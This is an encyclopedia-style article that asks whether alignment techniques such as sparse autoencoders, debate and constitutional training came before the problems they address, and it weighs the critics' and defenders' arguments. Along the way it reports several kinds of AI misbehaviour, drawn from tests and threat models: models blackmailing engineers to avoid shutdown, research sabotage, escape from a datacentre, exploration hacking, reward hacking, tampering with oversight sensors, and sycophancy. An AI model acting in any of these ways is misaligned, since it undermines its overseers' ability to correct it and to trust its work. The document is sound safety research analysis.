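# Alignment techniques adopted before the problems they solve were defined

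## What it means for a technique to come before its problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Alignment techniques are methods for producing this behavior or checking for it. Several of the best-known techniques are solution-first, meaning that researchers developed and adopted them before anyone had written down exactly which failure each one should prevent. Critics think that solution-first work draws effort away from the main problems. Defenders reply that useful techniques usually precede well-defined problems. Others accept this order as long as the technique later passes a test tied to a danger.

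The dispute centres on three techniques, one of which is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item will match a recognisable concept, which the activity of a single neuron often does not.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The method relies on the assumption that it is easier to argue for a truth than for a falsehood.

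In constitutional training, developers write principles, and either the model itself or another model uses them to judge the model's answers. These judgements replace much of the rating that humans would otherwise do.

### Four degrees of stating a problem

Whether a problem was "defined" by some date depends on how precise the definition has to be. The loosest statement of a problem is a general worry, such as "the model might deceive us". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), one of the founding papers on sparse autoencoders, opens with the worry that future AI systems might deceive people in pursuit of undesirable goals. That worry is a reason to do research, but it rules out very few methods, since almost any method that yields information about a model is relevant to it in some way.

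A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, with an account of what causes it. The remedy depends on that account. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with three possible explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from other parts of training. Safety training might also have left out situations in which the model acts through software tools, so that it fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from. They came to believe that this gap in safety training was largely responsible, which needed a different fix than a faulty reward would have.

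*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses "failure mode" in a second sense, where a technique's failure mode is a condition in which it has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. For debate, one such condition would be that people are no easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods.

A threat model also states who or what causes the harm, by what steps, in what setting and how severe the harm is. The term comes from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to fool a machine learning system, asks for the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to tell from the threat model whether the system protects against it. Alignment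 problems often involve no outside attacker. For those cases, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that learn to simulate their surroundings, asks for an equally explicit description of operating conditions, "without inventing an attacker".

*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, by the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, splits a threat model for very powerful AI into a development model, which explains how people come to build the system, and a risk model, which explains how the system leads to catastrophe. The picture of AI as a maximiser of some fixed goal includes a risk model, because such a system would seek power, survival and resources. It suggests remedies such as milder optimisation, but without a development model nobody can estimate how likely such a system is. The forecast that powerful AI will grow out of language models provides a plausible development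 model but no risk model, so it does not suggest a remedy. Shah thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either model.

The strictest way to state a problem is to specify a test that the technique could fail. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model a proposed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". An attacker with no limits can defeat the defence by altering the network itself, and if the defence's designers never set limits, they can dismiss every successful attack as one they had not meant to cover. The threat model also determines what kind of test is adequate. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an adversary searching for it may find it quickly.

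A test also needs a baseline, a simpler existing method to compare with the new one, and the choice of baseline determines what the test can show. Cunningham and colleagues compared their dictionary items with single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The comparison is evidence about which method gives the most interpretable dictionary, but not about whether a dictionary would catch deception better than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one labelled property. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends starting with a well-tuned linear probe whenever the target is known in advance.

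### One worry, worked through to a pass mark

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows what it takes to get from a technique, in this case debate, to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting.

The general worry is that the model might deceive us. The specific failure mode is that once an AI system's work becomes too hard for people to check, training may reward answers that convince the judge whether or not they are true. The system can then learn to submit false results wherever the judge can't detect them.

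The threat model is research sabotage by an AI agent that a company uses internally for AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no external connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period (for example, 12 hours on a task that would otherwise take one to two weeks of human labour) before returning something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The sabotage would be a false paper, perhaps based on faked data or a misleading experiment. Buhl and colleagues list malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre as separate threat models but do not develop either.

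The pass mark depends on three quantities: the agent's error rate *ε*, the number of actions *n* it takes in one run, and the smallest number of bad actions *Z* that would add up to successful sabotage. The expected number of bad actions in a run is *nε*, and the agent passes if a run is very unlikely to contain as many as *Z*. In an invented example, an agent that takes 2,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes two bad ones on average. The margin is wide if sabotage takes thirty bad actions, but the argument fails if it takes only three. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is the worst one the agent could choose, because they cannot tell where the judge goes wrong. The calculation also holds only if separate runs cannot coordinate.

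They do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. One large gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. To handle it, they ask whether the model has passed up substantial reward during training. They write that this narrower question means they need not define the "fuzzy notions" of scheming or of goals that generalise badly. So a researcher can reach an exact test while a related concept stays vague.

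A problem can also be defined exactly without being realistic. Much research on adversarial inputs lets the attacker change an image only very slightly. A defence that succeeds under this restriction may still fail against realistic attackers. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited but defend it because a defence that fails there will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

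### Three dates

People can invent a technique, adopt it widely and justify it as a response to a particular danger at different times, even decades apart.

Sparse autoencoders have the longest history. Cunningham and colleagues took the underlying method, sparse dictionary learning, from work that Olshausen and Field published in 1997, and applied it to language models in 2023. Most of the studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues appeared between 2024 and 2026. The justification is harder to date. In the 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues move from the worry about deception to a technical obstacle, polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. They define that obstacle precisely but don't name a system, setting or harm.

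Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. By October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) had called it one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Researchers had adopted debate, but developers may not have, since in 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art model that used it. Detailed justifications came years after the proposal. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues justified debate as a way to address research sabotage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) then did the same for reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

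Bai and colleagues introduced constitutional training in a 2022 paper, and in 2025 Dung and Mai counted it among the field's highly influential techniques. In 2026, Kutasov and colleagues justified a newer form of it by citing blackmail and sabotage by AI models, behaviour that Anthropic had reported only the year before.

Whether a technique came before its problem therefore depends on how one defines each. Scalable oversight was a named problem before debate existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed it as one of five problems in 2016, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that agenda with turning philosophical worries into technical ones. But debate came seven years before a threat model as specific as the datacentre case. Even a shared general threat model was still under discussion in November 2022, when DeepMind's *Clarifying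 AI X-risk* reviewed existing models and looked for a consensus within the company's safety team, partly to help the team choose research projects. For constitutional training, the answer depends on what one counts as the technique. The idea of a written constitution predates the blackmail tests, but the 2026 training data were a response to them.

A technique can be useful even if its justification comes late. Eight years after debate was invented, Kenton and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that it reduced reward hacking compared with a baseline in which one model faces the judge alone. Starting from the problem doesn't guarantee a useful result either. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that researchers working on future problems may study mitigations that turn out to be "infeasible, disproportionate,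 or unnecessary".

### Reuse and basic research

Researchers who have identified a problem often solve it with an existing method from elsewhere, which can look like solution-first work from outside. Cunningham and colleagues did this openly to address polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to unrelated things. They started from the hypothesis that this happens because a model stores more features than it has neurons. They then recognised the task of recovering those features as "the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning" and adopted its methods. Their work was solution-first only in relation to deception, the danger mentioned in the paper's introduction.

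Basic researchers, by contrast, don't need a threat model, because they promise no application. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), an essay critical of research into models' inner workings, complains that most of it "isn't even aimed at being useful right now". That would hardly be a criticism of basic science, but it is a criticism of researchers who have promised safety benefits. Anyone who offers a theory of impact, which is an account of how a line of research would lead to safer AI, has made such a promise, and others can check it.

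Interpretability has attracted many such promises. Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 of them, from auditing a trained model for deception to giving regulators better tools. One entry was the question "do we even need a theory of impact?", on the ground that understanding opaque systems could hardly fail to help. A small discussion group rated the entries, and its favourite was the idea that interpretability would speed up other alignment research, which does not specify a particular danger. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since distinguished between focused projects, which can start from a theory of change, and exploratory ones, which can start from a setting that is useful under many assumptions. The team also wants empirical feedback from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety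 goal nobody can yet test.

### Three possible distortions

If researchers adopt a technique before defining the problem it solves, they may later define the problem to fit the technique. This could happen in threat models, evaluations and claims of progress, and the evidence of it would be different in each.

A distorted threat model describes only the danger that the technique can handle and doesn't mention the rest. A threat model can be narrow without being distorted, as the work on slightly altered images shows. Stronger evidence of distortion would be that the technique ran into a limit, and its proponents then redefined the danger to fit within that limit and stopped mentioning what they had excluded. Distortion would be less likely if people with no stake in the technique had arrived at the same threat model, or if its proponents had listed the excluded dangers where readers can find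 them.

Evaluations give distorted results when they test what is easy to measure or what the technique already improves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks that the designers had specified beforehand. Two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour, and the designers of only 34% stated which risks they had left out. These figures show that there is room for distortion, but not that any technique caused it. More direct evidence comes from comparing tests that resemble the training scenarios with tests that don't. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios resembling their own blackmail test, misbehaviour fell on that test but not on separate held-out measures. There is less reason to suspect distortion when a technique improves scores on tests its developers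 neither wrote nor trained on.

Claims of progress can mislead even when the test is sound. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, warns of the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. If a "safety" score rises whenever models become more capable in general, reporting the rise as safety progress counts the same gain twice. Comparing models of equal capability avoids this error, and any gain that remains is evidence that the score measures more than general capability. Researchers studying image corruption proposed measures with this control early on, but later work gradually moved away from them.

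A score can also be a poor guide to harm. In data that Yu and colleagues compiled, Claude 3 Haiku refuses 95% of requests for hateful content and 98% of requests for self-harm content. But when weighted by how often users make each kind of request, the estimated exposure to hateful content is about six times the exposure to self-harm content.

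## The view that available techniques draw research away from the main problems

A technique can do harm by occupying people who might otherwise have worked on something more important, even if it doesn't distort anyone's description of a danger. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. The essay opens with an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes, the man admits that he lost them in the park and says he is searching here because "this is where the light is".

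Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on whatever they can make progress on today, rather than on the problems that could decide whether humanity survives very capable AI.

### How a field could drift towards easy problems

The argument rests mainly on a selection effect. Funders can easily see whether a researcher is producing results, but they can hardly measure how those results affect humanity's survival, so they judge researchers by their output. Researchers who choose hard problems produce few results and give up or lose their funding, while those who choose easy problems carry on. In time most of the field works on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

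Wentworth illustrates this with two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and soon has "some toy but tangible outputs". Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but both Bob and his funders have a reason to continue.

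The effect could be large even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose (with invented numbers) that fifty newcomers start on each kind of problem, and that each year 60% of those on the hard problem leave but only 10% of those on the easy one. After three years, about three people remain on the hard problem and thirty-six on the easy one. The figures would be the same if the easy problem were the one that mattered. So if Wentworth is right about selection, the popularity of debate or interpretability is weak evidence for or against its value.

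Wentworth concedes that under his model the easy things could turn out to be the right ones. His conclusion also requires the premise that the easy problems are not the bottlenecks, which he takes as given. He says that arguing for it properly would take hundreds of pages, because he would have to answer every researcher's account of why their own work is useful. He instead links to existing posts on the question and apologises to the researchers whose thinking he is about to speculate on.

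Wentworth also applies the selection model to companies. In his hypothetical example, a chief executive wants to win the race to human-level AI and needs a safety strategy, either from sincere concern or as political cover. One adviser believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds views that someone could stretch into a case for racing. The executive adopts the second adviser's views, which become even friendlier to racing as they spread through the company. Because the executive is choosing between descriptions of the danger, the example would explain how a distorted threat model could become official policy. He offers no evidence from any company's decisions.

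Other critics suspect a commercial motive behind interpretability. Companies may profit from understanding their models, and young researchers learn engineering skills that pay well elsewhere. Defenders answer that the field's popularity can be explained by its well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most alignment research lacks. People like work where they can tell whether they are succeeding. This is a good reply to the charge of bad incentives, but it doesn't address the story of Alice and Bob, in which quick feedback is what draws people towards easy problems.

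Newcomers lean towards easy problems even before any funder has judged them. Selection by funders can't explain this, so Wentworth adds a psychological explanation that he calls "flinching away". In his example, Carol, another newcomer, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases, this would make failures undetectable and deprive researchers of the feedback they need to train the system, validate it or correct their own mistakes. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees no place to start and within seconds goes back to thinking about something easier.

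Any reasons Carol gives for her choice of work come after she has made it. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and say that it is impossible to solve otherwise. She may say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that near-term AI will solve the harder one. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work addresses the main problems, because the people around her treat it as useful. He expects anyone argued out of one rationalisation to find another quickly.

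This account is hard to test, because a researcher with good reasons for studying a simpler problem would say the same things as someone avoiding the harder problem. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, assumed in their safety case for debate that separate runs of an agent cannot coordinate, which is the kind of simplifying assumption Wentworth describes. But they stated it openly, so other researchers can examine whether it holds without knowing why it was made.

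Wentworth proposes recruiting people about as technically skilled as a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field. He blames the present situation on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, whose members he considers fairly typical science undergraduates. In his experience, physicists see ways to start on the hard problems where others see none. By his own argument this is weak evidence, since Bob also felt that he was making progress.

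Some researchers reject the premise that Wentworth leaves unargued. They think the field's real mistake was to stay with theory for too long. Early arguments about dangerous AI relied on analogies with evolution and on idealised agents, some with infinite computing power. The neural networks that later succeeded did not fit these arguments, because they run on finite hardware, their training is not much like evolution, and researchers can inspect and alter their internals. Even a correct theorem about idealised agents gave engineers nothing they could use. On this view, researchers turned to experiments because the evidence about AI had changed.

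That history justifies criticism of the early theory, but it doesn't show that current experiments address the right problem. The two sides often discuss different systems, and their underlying disagreement is over whether lessons from models that people can still check will hold for models that can outsmart their overseers. Those lessons might not hold in Carol's sensor problem, because tampering would remove the feedback that experiments depend on.

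### Precedents in other fields

The idea is much older than AI alignment. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything needs pounding, which he called the "law of the instrument." Kaplan thought scientists likewise tend to formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are already good at.

Kaplan was writing about individual habits, but Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) found something similar in organisations. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* describes "organised anarchies", which have inconsistent goals, methods that their members don't fully understand, and participants who come and go. Universities were the main example, though alignment research would fit the description quite well. In these organisations, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decision arrive more or less independently,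 and decisions depend on which of these are present at the time. The paper describes a solution as somebody's product, "an answer actively looking for a question". Its example is the computer, which is more than something a payroll department discovers when it needs one.

Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. In each period, every decision maker works on whichever open choice is closest to completion, and problems attach to choices by a similar rule. This resembles Wentworth's claim that effort goes where results are near. But the simulation doesn't test the phrase about solutions looking for problems, because Cohen and colleagues kept the model simple by leaving out the matching of particular solutions to particular problems. They represented solutions only by a number that scales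 how much work gets done. They also didn't regard having a solution before its problem as a plain mistake, since they wrote that people in an organisation often do not know what the question is until they know the answer.

Cancer research offers a better-documented case. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura used interviews and laboratory observation to explain how one approach came to dominate the field in the United States. The approach combined a theory, that certain normal genes can turn into cancer-causing "oncogenes", with new tools for cutting and recombining DNA. By the early 1980s, laboratories could buy the materials by post and follow the procedures from a manual. The US National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 in 1987.

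Fujimura argues that the package gave scientists "doable" problems, meaning ones that a laboratory can tackle with tools and staff it has or can cheaply get, and whose results will satisfy funders and journals. One senior investigator told her that a new assistant professor must produce preliminary data quickly to win a grant, and therefore "doesn't go to the fundamental problems that are very difficult". A graduate student recalled a professor's advice: "There's the funding, go for it." She found that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

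Other work received less support. The National Cancer Institute cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, although its director gave scientific reasons for the cut. The package also affected how people described cancer. Fujimura writes that for many of them it became a disease of the DNA, to be studied with the new tools.

There is good evidence that the mechanism Wentworth describes can operate in a real science. The same case illustrates his concession, because the doable problem turned out to be important. In 1998 US regulators approved trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that targets the product of an oncogene. Nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money. Cancer researchers could eventually check their ideas on patients, but alignment researchers can't yet do the equivalent for the systems Wentworth worries about.

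### Nineteen purposes for one method

Within alignment, critics most often point to interpretability. Their strongest evidence is a list by a supporter, Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, from March 2022. Its 19 entries share little besides the method. Developers might use interpretability to check a finished model before release, or build it into training. Rival companies might use it to verify each other's systems. Striking examples of deceptive models might persuade the industry to slow down. Under a proposal called microscope AI, people would study how a system does complex tasks and then do them themselves, without ever deploying the system as an agent.

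Some of these uses may conflict. When a small group discussed the list, Nanda favoured auditing finished models and doubted that the tools would keep working if they were used in training, since training might teach a model to get around them. Others in the group took the opposite view.

Nanda listed possible uses for a method he already had, as one would expect with a solution-first technique. Someone who started from a danger would be expected to list methods for dealing with it. Nanda later defended his approach, writing that it is better to have many theories of impact in mind than to work backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

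Whether many theories are safer than one depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If each of the 19 had an independent 5% chance of working out, the chance that at least one would is about 62%. But most of them require researchers to read the internals of large models reliably. If there is only a 10% chance that researchers will be able to do that, the chance that at least one of the theories that depend on it works out is at most 10%, however many there are.

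Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of Nanda's list. His main objection is that for almost any goal on the list, some other method would probably work better. For example, Nanda suggests that interpretability could help predict future systems, and cites the discovery of induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated sequence. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, along with a jump in the model's ability. Segerie replies that researchers could already see the jump by testing whether the model could copy random text, and that interpretability explained it afterwards.

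Segerie was most critical of the hope that interpretability would catch deception. Researchers at the time could work out, for example, how a small model decides which of two names completes a sentence, but he could not see how a collection of such findings would add up to a deception detector. He cited a scale by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer some means of dealing with deception, and he put the field at level two.

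Interpretability may also find no plan to seize power in a deceptive model, because a model that has never had the chance need not contain one. It might still seize power when the chance comes. Segerie quoted Hubinger, who compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Segerie also complained that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. He argued that even complete success in interpretability would leave the many dangers that don't involve a deceptive AI.

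Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. Rohin Shah defended interpretability because it might provide new capabilities that other alignment techniques could build on. In debate, for instance, each AI system might criticise its opponent's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Segerie had also objected that interpretability could help make AI more powerful, and that training against it could teach a model to evade it. Shah answered that both objections apply to any method for building aligned models. Abram Demski argued that unimpressive results so far are a reason to do better work and only weak evidence against the theories of impact.

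The replies were less favourable about how much effort interpretability deserved. Ngo agreed that people were probably giving it too much weight, based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers. Ryan Greenblatt thought that attempts to reverse-engineer models from their smallest parts would have to meet very ambitious goals to be useful, and were far from meeting them. He wrote in 2023 that researchers' explanations typically performed worse than much smaller models, even though the researchers had picked the easiest parts to explain.

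Segerie later graded each claim in his post by how likely he now thought it was to be right, and withdrew some of them. Sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected, and he admitted he had been too confident. He had doubted them partly because friends had tried the idea earlier without success. Simple probes had caught models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, and seemed to generalise well. He had also been wrong to fear that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish, and he regretted dismissing the value of understanding models for its own sake.

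He did not change his mind about priorities. Behavioural tests had produced the first major audits of deception, and he still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer models, that clearly beat older methods on a realistic task. He mentioned one company's claim to have done this with sparse autoencoders, but thought the task might still be a toy example. The retraction therefore supports both sides to some extent. Interpretability made progress that a careful critic had thought unlikely, which is a reason not to write off a technique early. But that progress doesn't show that interpretability did better than the alternatives, which is the comparison that matters for the claim that techniques draw effort away.

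Critics and practitioners partly agree on that narrower point. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda argued that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though he thought the field still needed people. He was then running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which has since changed course.

### What a survey of the whole field records

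Interpretability could be an unusual case. Arb Research surveys the whole field of technical AI safety in an annual "shallow review". The 2025 edition covers roughly 70 research agendas and 800 links, and includes a theory of change for most of the agendas.

Some of these statements give little explanation. The entry for sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, moves from a principled decomposition of a model's activity to "identify deception and other misbehaviors" without explaining the steps between. It lists 44 outputs for the year, twice as many as the entry for AI control, which studies how to safely get useful work from a system that may be trying to sabotage that work. The debate entry lists three aims, including helping people supervise strong agents, and describes the aims as necessary but probably not sufficient for safety.

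At least two of the review's entries give the same theory of change, word for word. These are *Inference-time* (2025), on steering a model's internal activity while it runs, and *Inoculation prompting* (2025), on deliberately prompting mild misbehaviour during training. Both list the same assumptions under which current methods would be enough, such as that language models "don't seem very dangerous". The description of inoculation prompting, just above its theory of change, identifies a specific failure mode, in which a model that misbehaves mildly becomes more inclined to all kinds of bad behaviour. The vagueness in that entry therefore comes from the reviewers' template, and isn't evidence that the technique lacks a purpose of its own.

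So it matters a lot who wrote the purposes. The reviewers say that they are not specialists in almost any of the agendas and spent about two hours on each, though they asked 50 researchers for a quick check. They explain in *Methodology* that they also added their own "best guess" about which core problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. They used language models for some of the sorting, and one listed organisation found invented paper titles in its entry. The review is a useful overview of the field, but we can't use it to determine why researchers chose their methods.

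The core problems come from a 2023 list by David "davidad" Dalrymple. According to the review's *Orthodox Problems* page (2025), research agendas cover these problems very unevenly. The reviewers matched 29 agendas to the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 to the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. They matched only six to corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction and shutdown. They matched none to the problem that any plan sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

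These numbers don't fit the streetlight story neatly. Deceiving human supervisors is a hard problem, yet it has the second-largest number of agendas. Wentworth would presumably answer that most of those agendas don't really address it. The counts can't settle that, because they only record what the reviewers think would follow if an agenda succeeded. The survey also has a similar bias. Its compilers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things someone can already write a paper about. Slow work on ill-defined problems may be missing from the count as well as from the field.

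Staff estimates also support the critics. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models according to their outputs, as most companies do before release. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people apply simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems. Effort is clearly concentrated where there are products to improve, but this may not have taken people away from research on the hard problems, since many of the 500 might otherwise have been doing ordinary machine learning.

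### Safety scores that rise with capability

If researchers were drifting towards whatever is easy to improve, many safety scores should rise without any safety research. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, tested this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put each test on a common scale. They found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If *B* is the table of scores and *PC₁* the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

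Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They counted correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, which means a negative correlation shows that more capable models tended to do worse.

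| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in scalable oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; intended for scalable oversight experiments | 77.7% |
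| Discrim-Eval | Group differences in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A company could raise the first five scores by training a bigger model. Companies may also include such scores in safety reports despite warnings from a benchmark's designers. For example, one part of a bias test called BBQ is meant only as a comparison for the part that measures bias. The comparison part has a correlation of 76.8%, and Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety metric.

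The result for scalable oversight bears directly on debate, but it is weaker than it looks. GPQA and QuALITY supply hard questions for oversight experiments, but those experiments need to measure how much a method helps a weaker judge reach the right answer, rather than how well a model scores on the questions itself. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction about the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches reality. It can isolate this when used to compare methods on a single model, but across models it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But they also argue that oversight research has in practice drifted towards getting better answers on mathematics and question-answering tasks, which would be a case of the effect Wentworth describes.

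The results at the bottom of the table are some evidence against critics who treat easily measured problems as unimportant. Sycophancy is simple to test, and it got worse as models became more capable, so companies could not count on scale to fix it. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be different for current ones. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since the benchmark may measure something that has little to do with safety.

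Starting from the danger does not protect researchers from this problem either. Ren and colleagues describe two traditional ways of choosing safety research: working down from large risks to concrete tasks, and patching flaws in existing systems. Their example of the first is aligning language models with human preferences, but the standard benchmarks for that work, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly track capability. They found it hard to predict from argument alone which benchmarks would do so, and they recommend that designers measure and report the correlation.

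## The view that useful techniques usually precede well-defined problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it gave up that aim in favour of more modest projects that it can test on today's models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to some of the reasoning behind the decision, such as the focus on theories of change and on work that pays off within ten years. Ngo thought such reasoning steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths".

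He also offered what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton would have struggled to predict how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had the theory. Limiting him to plans he expected to work within ten years would have made things even worse.

In his 2023 reply to Segerie's criticism of interpretability, Ngo recommended working on deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers get rapid feedback from reality. He thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and too little working forwards from what they can already investigate. Segerie answered that the appeal to unforeseeable breakthroughs "proves too much", since it could support almost any project, and people still have to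 compare projects on their merits. Ngo's criteria narrow the choice, but Wentworth thinks one of them, rapid feedback, draws researchers towards easy problems.

### Problems that nobody can state yet

Lucius Bushnaq, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, has a more specific reason for studying existing networks first. He thinks the main alignment problems contain concepts that nobody can yet express in mathematics or code. In a well-known example, nobody knows how to formally instruct a superintelligence to copy a strawberry without destroying the world, partly because "strawberry" and "destroying" are fuzzy concepts in people's heads. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, answers questions about strawberries correctly. If researchers understood how it does so, they might be less confused about what such a concept is.

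Bushnaq makes a similar argument about goals: to reliably give an AI system a goal, people first need to know what a goal is inside a network. He doesn't expect to find a tidy "goal circuit" in current models. A language model produces text one step at a time, and goals probably show up only over many steps, so he would start by working out how a model reasons within a single step. Similarly, predicting what a computer program will do after running for a year seems almost hopeless without knowing what each of its functions does, though that knowledge alone isn't enough.

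He wants to explain only what GPT-4 does that engineers in 2006 couldn't have programmed, such as holding a conversation. He guesses that much of GPT-4 consists of stored facts and common word sequences, and those engineers already knew how to build a large database, so he doesn't need a complete blueprint.

One interpretability result shows how a technique can uncover something to explain. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. They used linear probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, then altered that activity and confirmed that the network used this information to predict moves. Several mathematical theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect an internal board. The probes therefore gave theorists a much more specific question than how networks work, namely why a network trained only on moves would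 represent the board.

If Bushnaq is right, researchers will identify some failure modes only by studying networks, so they can't start from those failure modes. This isn't true of every alignment problem, since Buhl and colleagues set a pass mark for sabotage without defining scheming. Bushnaq's claim is also modest. One critic replied that people could understand a system's values today and still fail to predict what those values would lead to once it became far more intelligent. Bushnaq answered that he had promised only less confusion about what to aim for, not a solution.

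### Later benefits

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) defends the field by pointing to what it has already produced. Potts, of Stanford University, wrote the essay for a meeting of interpretability researchers in August 2025. He has seen several topics, including neural networks, go from obscurity to the centre of AI, and is reluctant to dismiss any area outright.

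His examples begin in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus devised a way to trace a network's output back to its input and used it to find a leading image classifier. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Other researchers studied how models represent word order and found schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible.

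These are real benefits, so it is wrong to say that interpretability has no uses. But nearly all of Potts's examples made models more capable, which doesn't by itself make them safer. He also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis guided by intuition. Under that definition, it would be surprising if interpretability had never helped, and the examples provide little evidence about any particular technique, such as sparse autoencoders.

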